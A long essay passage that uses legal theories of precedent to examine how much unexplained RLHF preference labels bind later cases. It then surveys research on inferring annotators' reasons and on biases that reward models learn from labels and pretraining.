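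The remaining objection is that annotators answer to the designers, who set up the process. Buyl and colleagues make a related point by contrasting judges, who work within established frameworks, with annotators, whom the developers select or design. Coyne compares annotators to independent agencies, which governments create and then leave to decide independently. Developers could give annotators the same freedom. But an agency's independence usually depends on rules that stop ministers from dismissing its members for unwelcome decisions. InstructGPT's contractors got their jobs partly by agreeing with the researchers, and today's reviewers work under guidelines that can change from week to week. Coyne has shown that annotators could have authority, but the documented pipelines give little sign that they do.

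Coyne also doesn't think labelers should have this authority everywhere. He recommends the authority model for political controversies, such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. For tone he recommends extension, possibly mixed with evidence about what customers like, because companies have a property interest in how their products talk. Tone is one of the areas where human labels still matter most, so the people who supply them would mostly be clerks even if developers followed his advice.

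### Annotators as jurors

Annotators seem more like jurors than judges. Jurors are lay people who decide a single case without giving reasons, and they have real authority. Coyne borrows from the political philosopher David Estlund the idea that people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. But jurors hear both sides and deliberate together, and English judges have not been able to punish them for a verdict since 1670. Annotators generally work alone, for a company that can replace them.

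But even a jury's verdict binds only the parties, and the next jury is free to decide a similar case differently. This is at most partly because a verdict comes without reasons and so gives later courts no legal principle to follow, since some decisions with full reasons also bind only the parties.

The leading example is the English case *Haynes v Qualcast (Wolverhampton) Ltd* (1959), in which a metal moulder was injured at work. His employer had protective clothing available but had neither ordered nor advised him to wear it. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, thought earlier decisions obliged him to find the employer negligent. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that whether an employer took reasonable care is a question of fact, of the kind juries used to answer, and that a judge's answer to it is not a precedent. The Lords took the same position three months later in *Cavanagh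 v Ulster Weaving Co. Ltd* (1959).

The duty to take reasonable care is law and binds everyone. What counts as reasonable depends on the worker's experience, the danger and the equipment, and that combination may never recur. Courts also make far too many findings about what was reasonable. Lord Somervell warned in the moulder's case that the system of precedent would die of a surfeit of authorities if lawyers could cite them all.

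Most preference labels answer a question of this kind, since asking which reply is more helpful to a particular person is much like asking whether a particular employer was careful enough. If annotators had more authority, their labels would be proper verdicts, but verdicts still set no precedent. The closest thing to law in the InstructGPT project was the instruction that ranked helpfulness above truthfulness, and OpenAI wrote it. RLHF then lets the verdicts shape later cases, which courts do not allow. Developers can defend this by arguing that thousands of verdicts are good evidence of how people apply a vague standard, but in that case the labels are again testimony rather than verdicts.

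In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) turned the comparison into a working system for deciding whether online comments are toxic. An ordinary classifier learns the majority's label, so the minority's view disappears without anyone deciding that it should. The *Jury Learning* system instead learns to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment. The person running it chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly among four racial groups. The system fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their ratings, repeats the draw many times and reports a typical verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse that verdict.

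Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members found among the annotators of a large toxicity dataset. Using the juries changed 14% of the classifications. The researchers' system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

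Coyne counts jury learning as an example of the authority model because the verdict depends on who the jurors are. But the authority probably doesn't belong to the jurors. They never see the comment or agree to serve, and the moderator can change the verdict by changing the jury. Gordon and colleagues themselves describe the method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". The moderator openly chooses whose judgments count, a choice that goes unnoticed in an ordinary pipeline.

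Their system depends on knowing who gave each rating, but a basic preference label does not identify the annotator. A law report always names the court, because lawyers need to know whom its decision binds.

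## How far a decision without reasons binds

Courts and scholars still debate which parts of a judgment bind later courts, as Capps notes in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (2026). According to *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023), the US Supreme Court alone has recently suggested four accounts of a case's holding. The holding might be the proposition that this outcome follows from these facts, the main rationale for the outcome, any condition without which the outcome would have been different, or any proposition in the reasoning that led the court to its conclusion. When a court gives no opinion, later judges can be sure only that this outcome followed from these facts. Two formal models let us count how many new cases that settles.

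### The result model and the reason model

Both models describe a case as a list of factors, where a factor is a fact that favours one side. The philosopher John Horty formalised both, and his reason model draws on earlier work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) restates both in the same notation.

Suppose side A won the precedent. Write X for the factors present in that case and Y for the factors present in a new one. X_A and X_B are the factors in X that favour A and B, and Y_A and Y_B are the same for the new case. On the result model, the precedent requires a decision for A in the new case exactly when

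X_A ⊆ Y_A and Y_B ⊆ X_B

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case must have every factor that favoured A in the precedent, and B must have nothing on its side that it lacked then. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*: if A won on those facts, it must certainly win on these. The court's opinion plays no part in the test.

The reason model adds R, the set of factors that the court gave as its reason. R must come from X_A, because a court cannot base a decision for A on a factor that was missing or that favoured B. The decision then ranks reasons against each other. Any set of A factors that includes R outranks any set of B factors that was present in the precedent:

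U < V whenever U ⊆ X_B and R ⊆ V

A later court's decision creates rankings in the same way. The court may decide for either side as long as its new rankings do not reverse an old one. If every available reason for B would reverse an old ranking, the court must decide for A. With a single precedent, this happens exactly when R ⊆ Y_A and Y_B ⊆ X_B, which is the result model's test with R in place of X_A. The model assumes that the existing precedents do not contradict one another, which is a strong assumption to make about annotators' decisions.

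### Counting what one choice settles

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and an annotator compares two responses. Six factors might matter, each an advantage that one response has over the other. Response A may be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and be warm. Response B may be short, less alarming and in the format the user requested. Each factor is either present or absent, so there are 2^6 = 64 combinations. In the recorded case, A had all three of its advantages, B was shorter and less alarming, and the user had not asked for a particular format. The annotator chose A.

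On the result model, this choice settles a new case only if the case has all three A factors, which can happen in only one way. B may have neither of its two earlier advantages, either one alone, or both, which makes four possibilities. The choice therefore settles 1 × 4 = 4 combinations, including the recorded one, and leaves 60 open.

If the annotator gave accuracy as the only reason, a new case must have accuracy for the choice to bind it, but the referral and the warmth can each be present or absent. That leaves four possibilities on A's side and still four on B's, so the choice settles 16 combinations.

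| Reason given for choosing A | Possible sets of A factors | Possible sets of B factors | Combinations settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Accurate and refers to a doctor | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Accurate | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Each A factor left out of the reason doubles the number of combinations the decision settles. An annotator who named all three factors would settle only 4, the same as one who gave no reason. Mullins uses Horty's results to prove the general case, that the reason model reduces to the result model when every court gives the most cautious reason the facts allow.

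A choice without reasons can settle much more than this if the case is hard. Suppose A had been accurate but cold, with no referral, while B had all three of its advantages, and the annotator had still chosen A. Accuracy would then be the only possible reason, and the choice would settle all 32 combinations in which A is accurate. If A had all three of its advantages and B had none, the choice would settle only that combination. Developers could therefore do without some written reasons if they built pairs that set one quality against many. Ordinary preference data is not built this way, because the pairs are usually whatever the model happened to write.

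Stated reasons become more valuable as decisions accumulate. Suppose the next user asks for a one-line answer, only B complies, and all six factors are now present. The earlier choice does not settle this case, because the requested format is a new factor on B's side. The annotator picks B and gives the format as the reason, which ranks format above all three A factors and settles the 32 combinations in which B has the requested format. Together, the two choices and their reasons settle 48 of the 64 combinations. Without the reasons, they would settle 12, 4 from the first choice and 8 from the second.

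### What is missing from a raw label

A preference label does not even settle the four combinations, because the result model starts from a list of factors already sorted by side. Stevens (2018) points out in *Reasoning by Precedent* that Horty and others who build such models set aside the difficulty of interpreting opinions and begin only once someone has identified the relevant aspects of the case and which way each one counts.

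In a court case, most of the information about which facts mattered comes from the opinion. Mullins relates the result model to Arthur Goodhart's theory that a precedent connects the "material facts" of a case with its outcome. These are the facts the court treated as important, and Mullins allows that the court's stated reasons may be indispensable for finding them. So applying a theory that gives stated reasons no binding force may still require the opinion to identify the material facts.

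Suppose someone has listed the six features of the ibuprofen case, but nobody knows which response each one favoured. Being short might have counted for B, or the annotator might have thought a short answer about drug interactions careless. A is certain to win again only if the new case is at least as strong for A whichever way each feature counts. Removing any of the five features present might remove a reason for A, and adding the requested format might add a reason for B. The label therefore settles only the recorded combination, which is 1 of the 64 possible. If nobody has made the list, the label settles nothing beyond that prompt and those two responses.

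Stevens gives the extreme example of a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room and punishes the other for doing the same. The parent explains that the cases are different because one child has a missing tooth. Any two situations differ in some way, so if any difference can justify a different decision, any two decisions are consistent.

Missing factors are also hard to interpret. In Mullins's example of a trade secrets dispute, proof that the defendant bribed an employee helps the plaintiff, but the absence of bribery does not help the defendant. A lack of evidence about a fact also does not show that the fact was absent. Similarly, a response without a referral to a doctor may have been rejected for that reason, or the annotator may not have thought about referrals at all.

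Common sense fills some of these gaps. Even without a written opinion, it is clear that accuracy counts in a response's favour, but it is much less clear how length, warmth or caution should count in a given conversation.

### Where a reward model's other answers come from

A reward model gives a score in all 64 combinations. A toy version shows how much those scores depend on the label. In it, a response's score is the sum of the weights of its features. The model trains on the ibuprofen label alone, with one step of size 1. As in ordinary Bradley-Terry training, the size of the correction is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice.

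Every weight starts at zero, so the model gives A a 50% chance and the correction is 0.5. The weights for accurate, referring and warm rise to 0.5. The weights for short and less alarming fall to −0.5, because the rejected response had those features, and the weight for format stays at zero. The score gap in the recorded case is now 1.5 − (−1.0) = 2.5, which gives the annotator's choice a 92% probability. The model also scores A higher in 62 of the 64 combinations. The responses tie in the other two, where there are no features at all or B's only advantage is the requested format. Brevity now counts against a response, so the model picks A even when A has no advantages and B is shorter.

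A second model starts with every weight at 1, on the assumption that all six features are good. The gap before training is 3 − 2 = 1, so the model gives A a 73% chance and the correction is 0.27. The three A weights rise to 1.27, the weights for short and less alarming fall to 0.73, and the format weight stays at 1. This model predicts the recorded choice with 91% confidence, almost the same as the first model. But it scores A higher in only 44 combinations, B higher in 19, and the two equally in one. The two models give opposite answers in 18 combinations, and the label gives almost no grounds for choosing between them.

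The second model also departs from the reason the annotator might have given. When accuracy is A's only advantage and B is both short and less alarming, the model scores B higher, 1.46 to 1.27. If the annotator had given accuracy as the reason, it would have decided that case for A.

Real reward models are in a better position, and their assumptions may well be good. They are built from language models trained on a great deal of writing about what people value, and they train on many thousands of labels, which would soon show that brevity is not always a fault. A judge also has to decide cases that no precedent settles, and her decisions there still have value. But she can tell that the question is open, and she is expected to argue for her answer as a new one. A reward model returns the same kind of number whether or not the labels settle the case. In the first toy model, a case where warmth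 is the only feature present gets a 62% preference for A, the same figure it would get if 62 of 100 annotators had chosen the warmer answer in exactly that situation.

### Should only rules bind?

Some legal theorists reject both of Horty's models. Alexander and Sherwin (2004), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, argue that if judges reasoned flawlessly, past opinions should have only the weight they naturally carry in moral reasoning. RLHF treats labels in much this way, as evidence to weigh along with everything else. But judges make mistakes, and Alexander and Sherwin think later judges will make fewer if they treat the rules set out in past decisions as authoritative. They prefer this rule model to reasoning from the results of past cases, but accept that its main drawback is resistance to change.

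If the annotator's reason were a strict rule, "choose the accurate response", it would settle all 32 combinations in which A is accurate. On the reason model, the decision settles only 16 of them. In the other 16, B also has the requested format, and a later annotator may use that new factor to choose B. On the rule model, she may do so only if she has the power to overrule. Stevens reports that Alexander and Sherwin would abolish distinguishing altogether, and that they consider this a small loss because the alternatives cannot show that precedents constrain anyone.

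The objection to Horty's model is fair, because the model checks whether a later decision reverses an earlier ranking but not whether the new factor is important enough to justify a different result. An annotator could choose a dangerously wrong answer about ibuprofen because it was one line long, as the user had asked, and the choice would still be consistent under the model. The strict rule prevents this. But it also requires the annotator to choose a rambling, accurate answer over a one-line reply that is nearly as accurate, even when the user has already spoken to a doctor and asked for one line.

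Lamond defends the more flexible view in a 2005 paper, excerpted in *Rules and Precedents* (2024). For him, a precedent is a decision about particular facts, and the ratio identifies the features that were sufficient reason for the result in that setting. Later courts must accept that the decision was right on its facts, but they need not treat it as having decided cases with different facts. He argues that this fits how courts work, since even courts that cannot overrule a precedent may distinguish it. If precedents were rules, lower courts would constantly be rewriting the rules of the courts above them.

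The rule model can allow for some looseness in real opinions. Courts seldom state a rule in exact words, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this shows only that rules drawn from cases may be vaguer than those drawn from statutes. In a later article of her own, also titled *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin (2006) writes that the rule is more often implicit in the court's explanations and the background facts taken together. A preference label has the facts but no explanations, so on the rule model it would normally bind nobody.

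Lamond's theory does not help with labels either, because preference data normally comes without reasons, and he expressly leaves out cases in which a court gives none. He limits his paper to cases in which a court gives a single judgment with a single ground. He thinks cases without reasons matter to practitioners, but that the central theoretical questions lie elsewhere.

### Reasons that are too broad or too narrow

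Stated reasons can also be bad guides to later cases. Sherwin describes Schauer's argument in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that judges are badly placed to make general rules. The dispute in front of them is vivid, so they take it to be more typical than it is. They also want a fair result for the people in the courtroom and may choose whatever rule produces one. The problem gets worse over time because people tend to settle disputes that clearly fall under a rule and go to court over the doubtful ones. A rule that gives the right result 99% of the time may look faulty to judges who mostly see the remaining 1%.

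The cases annotators happen to see can shape their reasons too. Someone who has just caught a false claim about drug interactions will naturally give accuracy as her reason. That reason also applies to a pair in which response A is accurate but cold, with no referral, and response B is short and less alarming. Had she seen that pair first, she might have chosen differently or given a different reason. Some annotation projects also seek out unusual cases. Anthropic's early crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, and a reason that suited those conversations could be much too strict for ordinary ones.

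Sherwin largely agrees with Schauer, but she thinks common-law habits correct some of the bias. Judges read earlier decisions and look for analogies in their facts, which shows them a wider range of situations than the dispute before them. She recommends that they decide on narrow grounds and treat a rule as tentative until it has worked in a good number of cases. An annotator who sees only the pair on her screen hasn't done that reading. She could still decide on narrow grounds, but she would lose most of what her reason adds. Naming accuracy and the referral settles 8 combinations, while also naming the warmth leaves only the 4 that her choice would have settled without a reason.

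Later courts can narrow a reason too. Mullins gives the example of common employment, an old doctrine that protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided it by reading the earlier decisions as limited to employees engaged in the same activity. In the ibuprofen case, a later decision-maker who disliked the accuracy reason could say that the annotator must have meant accuracy together with a referral, since the chosen response had both. Mullins proves that if courts may always do this, they can limit every precedent to its facts, and the reason model collapses into the result model, which reduces the 16 combinations to 4.

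Horty replies that this kind of narrowing is a form of overruling. Mullins agrees in part, calling it "constrained overruling" because the court must keep the old outcome and can add only factors that were present in the old case. He would generally limit it to courts that can overrule precedents anyway. Other decisions also make narrowing harder. Suppose a second annotator chose an accurate, warm response with no referral over a shorter one, and also gave accuracy as her reason. A later decision-maker then can't read both choices as depending on a referral. They could narrow only the first, but Mullins thinks this would look opportunistic. He thinks the pressure to avoid it comes more from the need for a coherent justification than from any formal rule.

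He also points out that a court cannot reinterpret a reason that nobody gave. If a new case has accuracy on A's side but no warmth and no referral, the result model allows a court to pass over the precedent without comment. If the earlier court gave accuracy as its reason, the later court at least has to explain why it reads the old decision more narrowly. This seems to me the most secure advantage of a stated reason, since it remains even if courts are free to narrow precedents.

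### How courts treat their own unexplained orders

American courts have had to decide how far an order without an opinion is binding. Until 1988, the Supreme Court had to rule on many kinds of appeal, and it decided many of them in a single line. In *Hicks v. Miranda* (1975), a federal trial court had struck down California's obscenity law. Some weeks later, the Supreme Court dismissed a separate challenge to the same law "for want of a substantial federal question". The trial court thought it could disregard the dismissal and stood by its judgment. The Supreme Court held that such a dismissal is a decision on the merits, which lower courts must follow. But when the Court declines to hear a case that it is free to refuse, it sets no precedent on the merits.

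Two years later, *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977) limited what these orders settle. The Court had affirmed, without an opinion, a decision against Pennsylvania's early filing deadline for independent candidates, and a Maryland court took this to mean that Maryland's early deadline was also invalid. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an unexplained affirmance prevents lower courts from reaching the opposite conclusion only on the "precise issues presented and necessarily decided", and that they should not read it as breaking new ground. Pennsylvania had also given candidates just 21 days to collect signatures, whereas Maryland had no such limit. The Pennsylvania candidates therefore had a factor in their favor that the Maryland candidate lacked, so their victory would not have settled his case under the result model either.

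The Court also held, in *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), that its own unexplained affirmances carry less weight with it than full opinions. They can still matter for a long time. In 1972 the Court used one sentence to dismiss *Baker v. Nelson*, an appeal by two men to whom Minnesota had refused a marriage licence. Some lower courts later held that the order no longer bound them because the law had developed since. Others, including the federal appeals court that upheld four states' bans on same-sex marriage in 2014, thought it still did. The Supreme Court overruled *Baker* in 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

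A newer dispute concerns emergency orders, which decide what happens while a case is pending. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025), the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to keep members of two independent agencies out of office during their lawsuits, and explained its decision only briefly. When a trial judge then reinstated three members of a different agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Court blocked the reinstatement in *Trump v. Boyle* (July 2025) and said that *Wilcox* controlled the case. It wrote that such orders are not conclusive on the merits but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the Court was now resting one poorly explained order on another.

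"Like cases" is hard to apply without reasons, as the Court's next major dispute on the subject showed. In August 2025, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Court partly blocked an order by Judge William Young of Massachusetts restoring research grants. Justice Gorsuch criticised Young for failing to follow an April emergency order about education grants, and wrote that lower courts may disagree with the Court's decisions but never defy them. Yet four justices, including Chief Justice Roberts, would have left Young's order fully in place. Young apologised from the bench and said he had not realised that such orders were precedents. Allison Burroughs, another judge in the same court, wrote soon afterwards that the emergency orders on grants had not been very clear.

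The older doctrine is the better guide to preference labels because it deals with decisions that have no explanation. Under it, such decisions bind only on issues the court must have decided. Identifying those issues requires more information than a label contains. A lawyer trying to work out what a one-line affirmance decided can read the lower court's opinion and the questions the parties put to the Supreme Court. An annotator's choice comes with a prompt and two responses, and often nobody has written down what question she was answering.

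### What a reason commits its giver to

Schauer explains in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. "I chose this response because it is accurate" applies to every accurate response, including many that the speaker has never seen. By giving that reason, she commits herself to some extent to choosing the accurate response next time, though another consideration may outweigh it. If she chooses an inaccurate response tomorrow, someone can fairly ask her what was different. If she had only pointed to the response she preferred, there would be much less to ask her about.

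This is also why it can be sensible to decide without giving reasons. Juries return verdicts without explanations, and trial judges often rule on an objection with a single word. They have to decide the matter in front of them and may have no considered view about the other cases their reasons would cover. Many annotators are in the same position. An annotator can know that one answer about ibuprofen is better without having a view on whether accuracy matters more than brevity in general. If a form requires a reason, she may write down the first one that sounds respectable.

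The commitment also belongs to the person who gives the reason. A judge speaks for her court, which will have to answer for her reasons in later cases. An annotator may never see a similar pair again, and her reason commits the company that employs her only if the company adopts it. A researcher might later study her choices and conclude that she must have been putting accuracy first. That conclusion may predict her future choices very well, but it doesn't commit her to them, because she has not agreed to put accuracy first.

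## Inferring the reasons behind labels afterwards

The lack of recorded reasons would matter much less if researchers could infer them from annotators' choices. This is much easier with thousands of labels than with one. If annotators keep choosing the answer with more history, whether or not it is longer, they probably want history. Several research groups have built tools for this kind of inference, and the tools find patterns that help predict new choices. It is harder to show that those patterns are the annotators' reasons.

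### Principles that reproduce the choices

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and produces preference labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go the other way. They look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original labels as possible. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each labelled pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
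2. A clustering algorithm groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. The researchers keep one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the labelled pairs. For every pair it picks a response or marks the principle as irrelevant, and the researchers compare its picks with the labels.
5. The researchers drop principles that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. They rank the rest by correct picks minus incorrect ones and keep the top few.

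The finished list is tested by giving it to a language model as instructions and counting how often the model picks the same response as the annotators.

The method works well when simple rules produced the labels. The researchers built 30 pairs from three rules, including a preference for cats over dogs and for lemon over raspberry ice cream, and the method's principles often closely matched the rules. For human choices they used AlpacaEval, in which four people judged each of 648 comparisons. They drew up principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about as often with the principles as without them. This result is hard to interpret because GPT-4o's choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences, so the principles may have had little to add.

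Findeis and colleagues reversed every label and ran the method again. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels without principles, but with 66% when given principles drawn from other reversed labels. The principles clearly carried information about the labels, even though they were reasons for choices that nobody had made. A list of principles can evidently describe a pattern in the labels without describing what any annotator was thinking. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and their software prints a warning whenever it generates a constitution.

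*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts with how the two responses in each pair differ, rather than asking a model to guess the reason for each choice. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its content and style, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's. Without using the labels, they then train a small network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from just 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair.

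Next, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 more pairs. If its answers don't correlate with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

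The researchers ran this on seven datasets and measured prediction by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, while a reward model fine-tuned on the same data averaged 0.766. By their calculation, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That share is 93% on choices by Arena's users but only 30% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so the list of features is missing most of what predicts the choices in Anthropic's data.

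The method misses some reasons because of its design. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. Their features also describe only the responses, not the prompt. If an annotator chose an answer about ibuprofen because it was accurate, or because this particular user needed a short one, the method would miss that reason.

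The best evidence that the features relate to annotators' reasons comes from Community Alignment, a dataset in which some annotators explained their choices. The method never used these explanations. A language model checked 5,000 of them and found that 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The difference is large, but about four in ten explanations matched none of the active features.

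The two methods also produce different lists from the same labels. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both lists into one regression, 34 of their features and 21 of the others remained significant, so each list contained information that the other lacked. Inverse Constitutional AI missed one of the largest effects, that Arena's users vote against refusals. Its principles tended to be broader, such as answering the question directly.

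### How annotators rank competing principles

Buyl and colleagues began with a fixed list of principles and asked how annotators applied them. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles from the public. For every pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which one adhered better to each principle, or that neither did. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Consensus**: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
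- **Conflict**: at least two principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference**: no principle favours either response.

If a user asks about a headache, "take an aspirin" may better follow the principle of being helpful, while "see a doctor" may better follow the principle of referring people to experts. The annotator has to decide which of these conflicting principles matters more.

The researchers applied this to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Principles conflicted in only 15 to 20% of pairs, and in the rest they agreed or favored neither response. Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary discretion when a label goes against a consensus of the principles, because a consensus should leave the annotator nothing to decide. Human labels did this 28.9% of the time on the Anthropic data. On the PKU data, the figure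 was 14.4% for annotators' general preferences, 14.0% when they judged safety alone and 20.0% when they judged helpfulness alone.

"Arbitrary" is probably too strong, because GPT-4o's judgements define the consensus. When GPT-4o itself chose between the responses, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect when a model is compared with its own judgements. The 28.9% is how often people disagreed with GPT-4o's reading of 21 principles that were not used to create the dataset. A single principle also counts as a consensus if the other 20 favour neither response, and an annotator might have had a good reason that was not on the list. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o may favour its perspective over human values, and that even a principle like "reject cruelty" takes discretion to apply.

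In the pairs where principles conflicted, they counted how often annotators sided with each principle over each of the others. They then gave every principle a priority weight, using the same formula that turns score gaps into probabilities in a reward model. If annotators sided with "reject cruelty" in 73% of its conflicts with "be helpful", a weight 1 higher for "reject cruelty" would fit that result. On the Anthropic data, the highest priorities were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom, which makes sense because Anthropic collected the data to reduce harm.

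No principle won every conflict. Under the reason model, a later decision-maker may rank two principles differently if the case has a new factor, so a mixed record does not prove that annotators were inconsistent. But a win rate of 73% cannot show whether the other 27% of cases differed in an important way or the annotators contradicted each other.

### What models learn from the labels

Even a perfect account of the annotators' reasons would not show what a model learns from their choices. Buyl and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the 21 principles with the annotators' ranking. They measured the share of pairs of principles that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed rankings 100%, and a random ranking would score about 50%.

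| Model | Difference from annotators, Anthropic data | Difference from annotators, PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama 3 | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral before RLHF | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models came fairly close. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a difference of 14.3% means about 30 pairs were in the wrong order. On the PKU data, the annotators' labels for helpfulness alone and safety alone differed from their general preferences by more, 25.6% and 32.1% respectively. On the Anthropic data, the reward models went against the consensus 21 to 23% of the time, less often than people did. Some of people's departures from the consensus may have been noise that training averaged out.

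Training with those reward models brought the language models no closer to the annotators. All four differences grew slightly, though by less than the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human priorities on to a language model. The result could also be due to how they measured a language model's priorities. They asked it which of two responses was better, whereas RLHF trains it to write responses. A model could learn to write what annotators like without getting any better at judging pairs.

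In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of an open reward model trained on three other datasets with those of a version also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo marked every conversation for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then gave each feature's "imprint", the number of points it adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

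Training on the pairs raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. So the reward model had learned much of what the dataset was meant to teach, but it still rewarded eloquence.

The new version still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs. In 8% of all pairs, it disagreed with the annotators where the earlier version had agreed. Many of these labels are open to question. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked as the annotators did, but on only 34% of those that both had ranked the other way. Revel and colleagues think noisy labels explain part of the mismatch. They also caution that some feature labels may change if a different language model assigns them,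 so their account of the reward model depends partly on GPT-4 Turbo.

### Why different reasons fit the same choices

Suppose that in every pair of a dataset the longer answer is also the more accurate one, and that annotators choose it 88% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model needs a score gap of 2 to predict this. It can get there by giving points for accuracy, for length or for both:

| Points for accuracy | Points for length | Chance of choosing a long, accurate answer over a short, inaccurate one | Chance of choosing a short, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one |
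|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three models fit the labels equally well, but they make completely different predictions about short, accurate answers. To choose between them, someone would have to collect pairs in which the longer answer is the less accurate one. A million more labels of the same kind would not help, and neither would a test on held-out pairs from the same dataset, because accuracy and length are correlated in both.

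Real datasets contain some pairs like that, so the problem is usually less extreme. But features of good writing often occur together, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) stresses that many reward functions can explain the same preferences, no matter how large the dataset is. An irrelevant feature may then be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

When the labels don't settle a question, the answer depends on the model developers started from, as with the two toy reward models in the ibuprofen example. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a similar effect in real reward models. They trained one from Meta's Llama and another from Google's Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. Each reward model then scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is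 the greatest thing ever?"

In a test of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences, the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest. In a later test, a Llama version gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and a Gemma version to words about relationships. The researchers traced the difference to the original language models, which gave these words different probabilities before any preference training.

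More labels reduced the difference, but in a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome this particular difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team had used a training method designed to preserve more of the original model.

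Few annotators will have compared one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Such answers are therefore a fair test of how reward models behave on cases the labels barely cover, but a poor guide to how the models differ on everyday requests. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides some evidence from ordinary responses. It reports that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, and that this holds among models trained on the same source of preference data.

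Length and style are the most familiar alternatives to the reasons developers hope explain preference labels. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies features that can raise a response's score without making it more helpful, including length, paragraphing, exclamation marks and bold text. In tests from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and other automatic judges chose structured responses, such as lists, 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. Findeis and colleagues found milder tendencies in human choices. On Arena, always choosing the overly long response matched 57% of the relevant choices, compared with 50% expected by chance.

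Developers can try to remove such a bias, but it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, overcorrected and favoured short wrong answers over correct ones.

Lamparth and colleagues show that correcting one problem can also create another. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in a response. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and did not change on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

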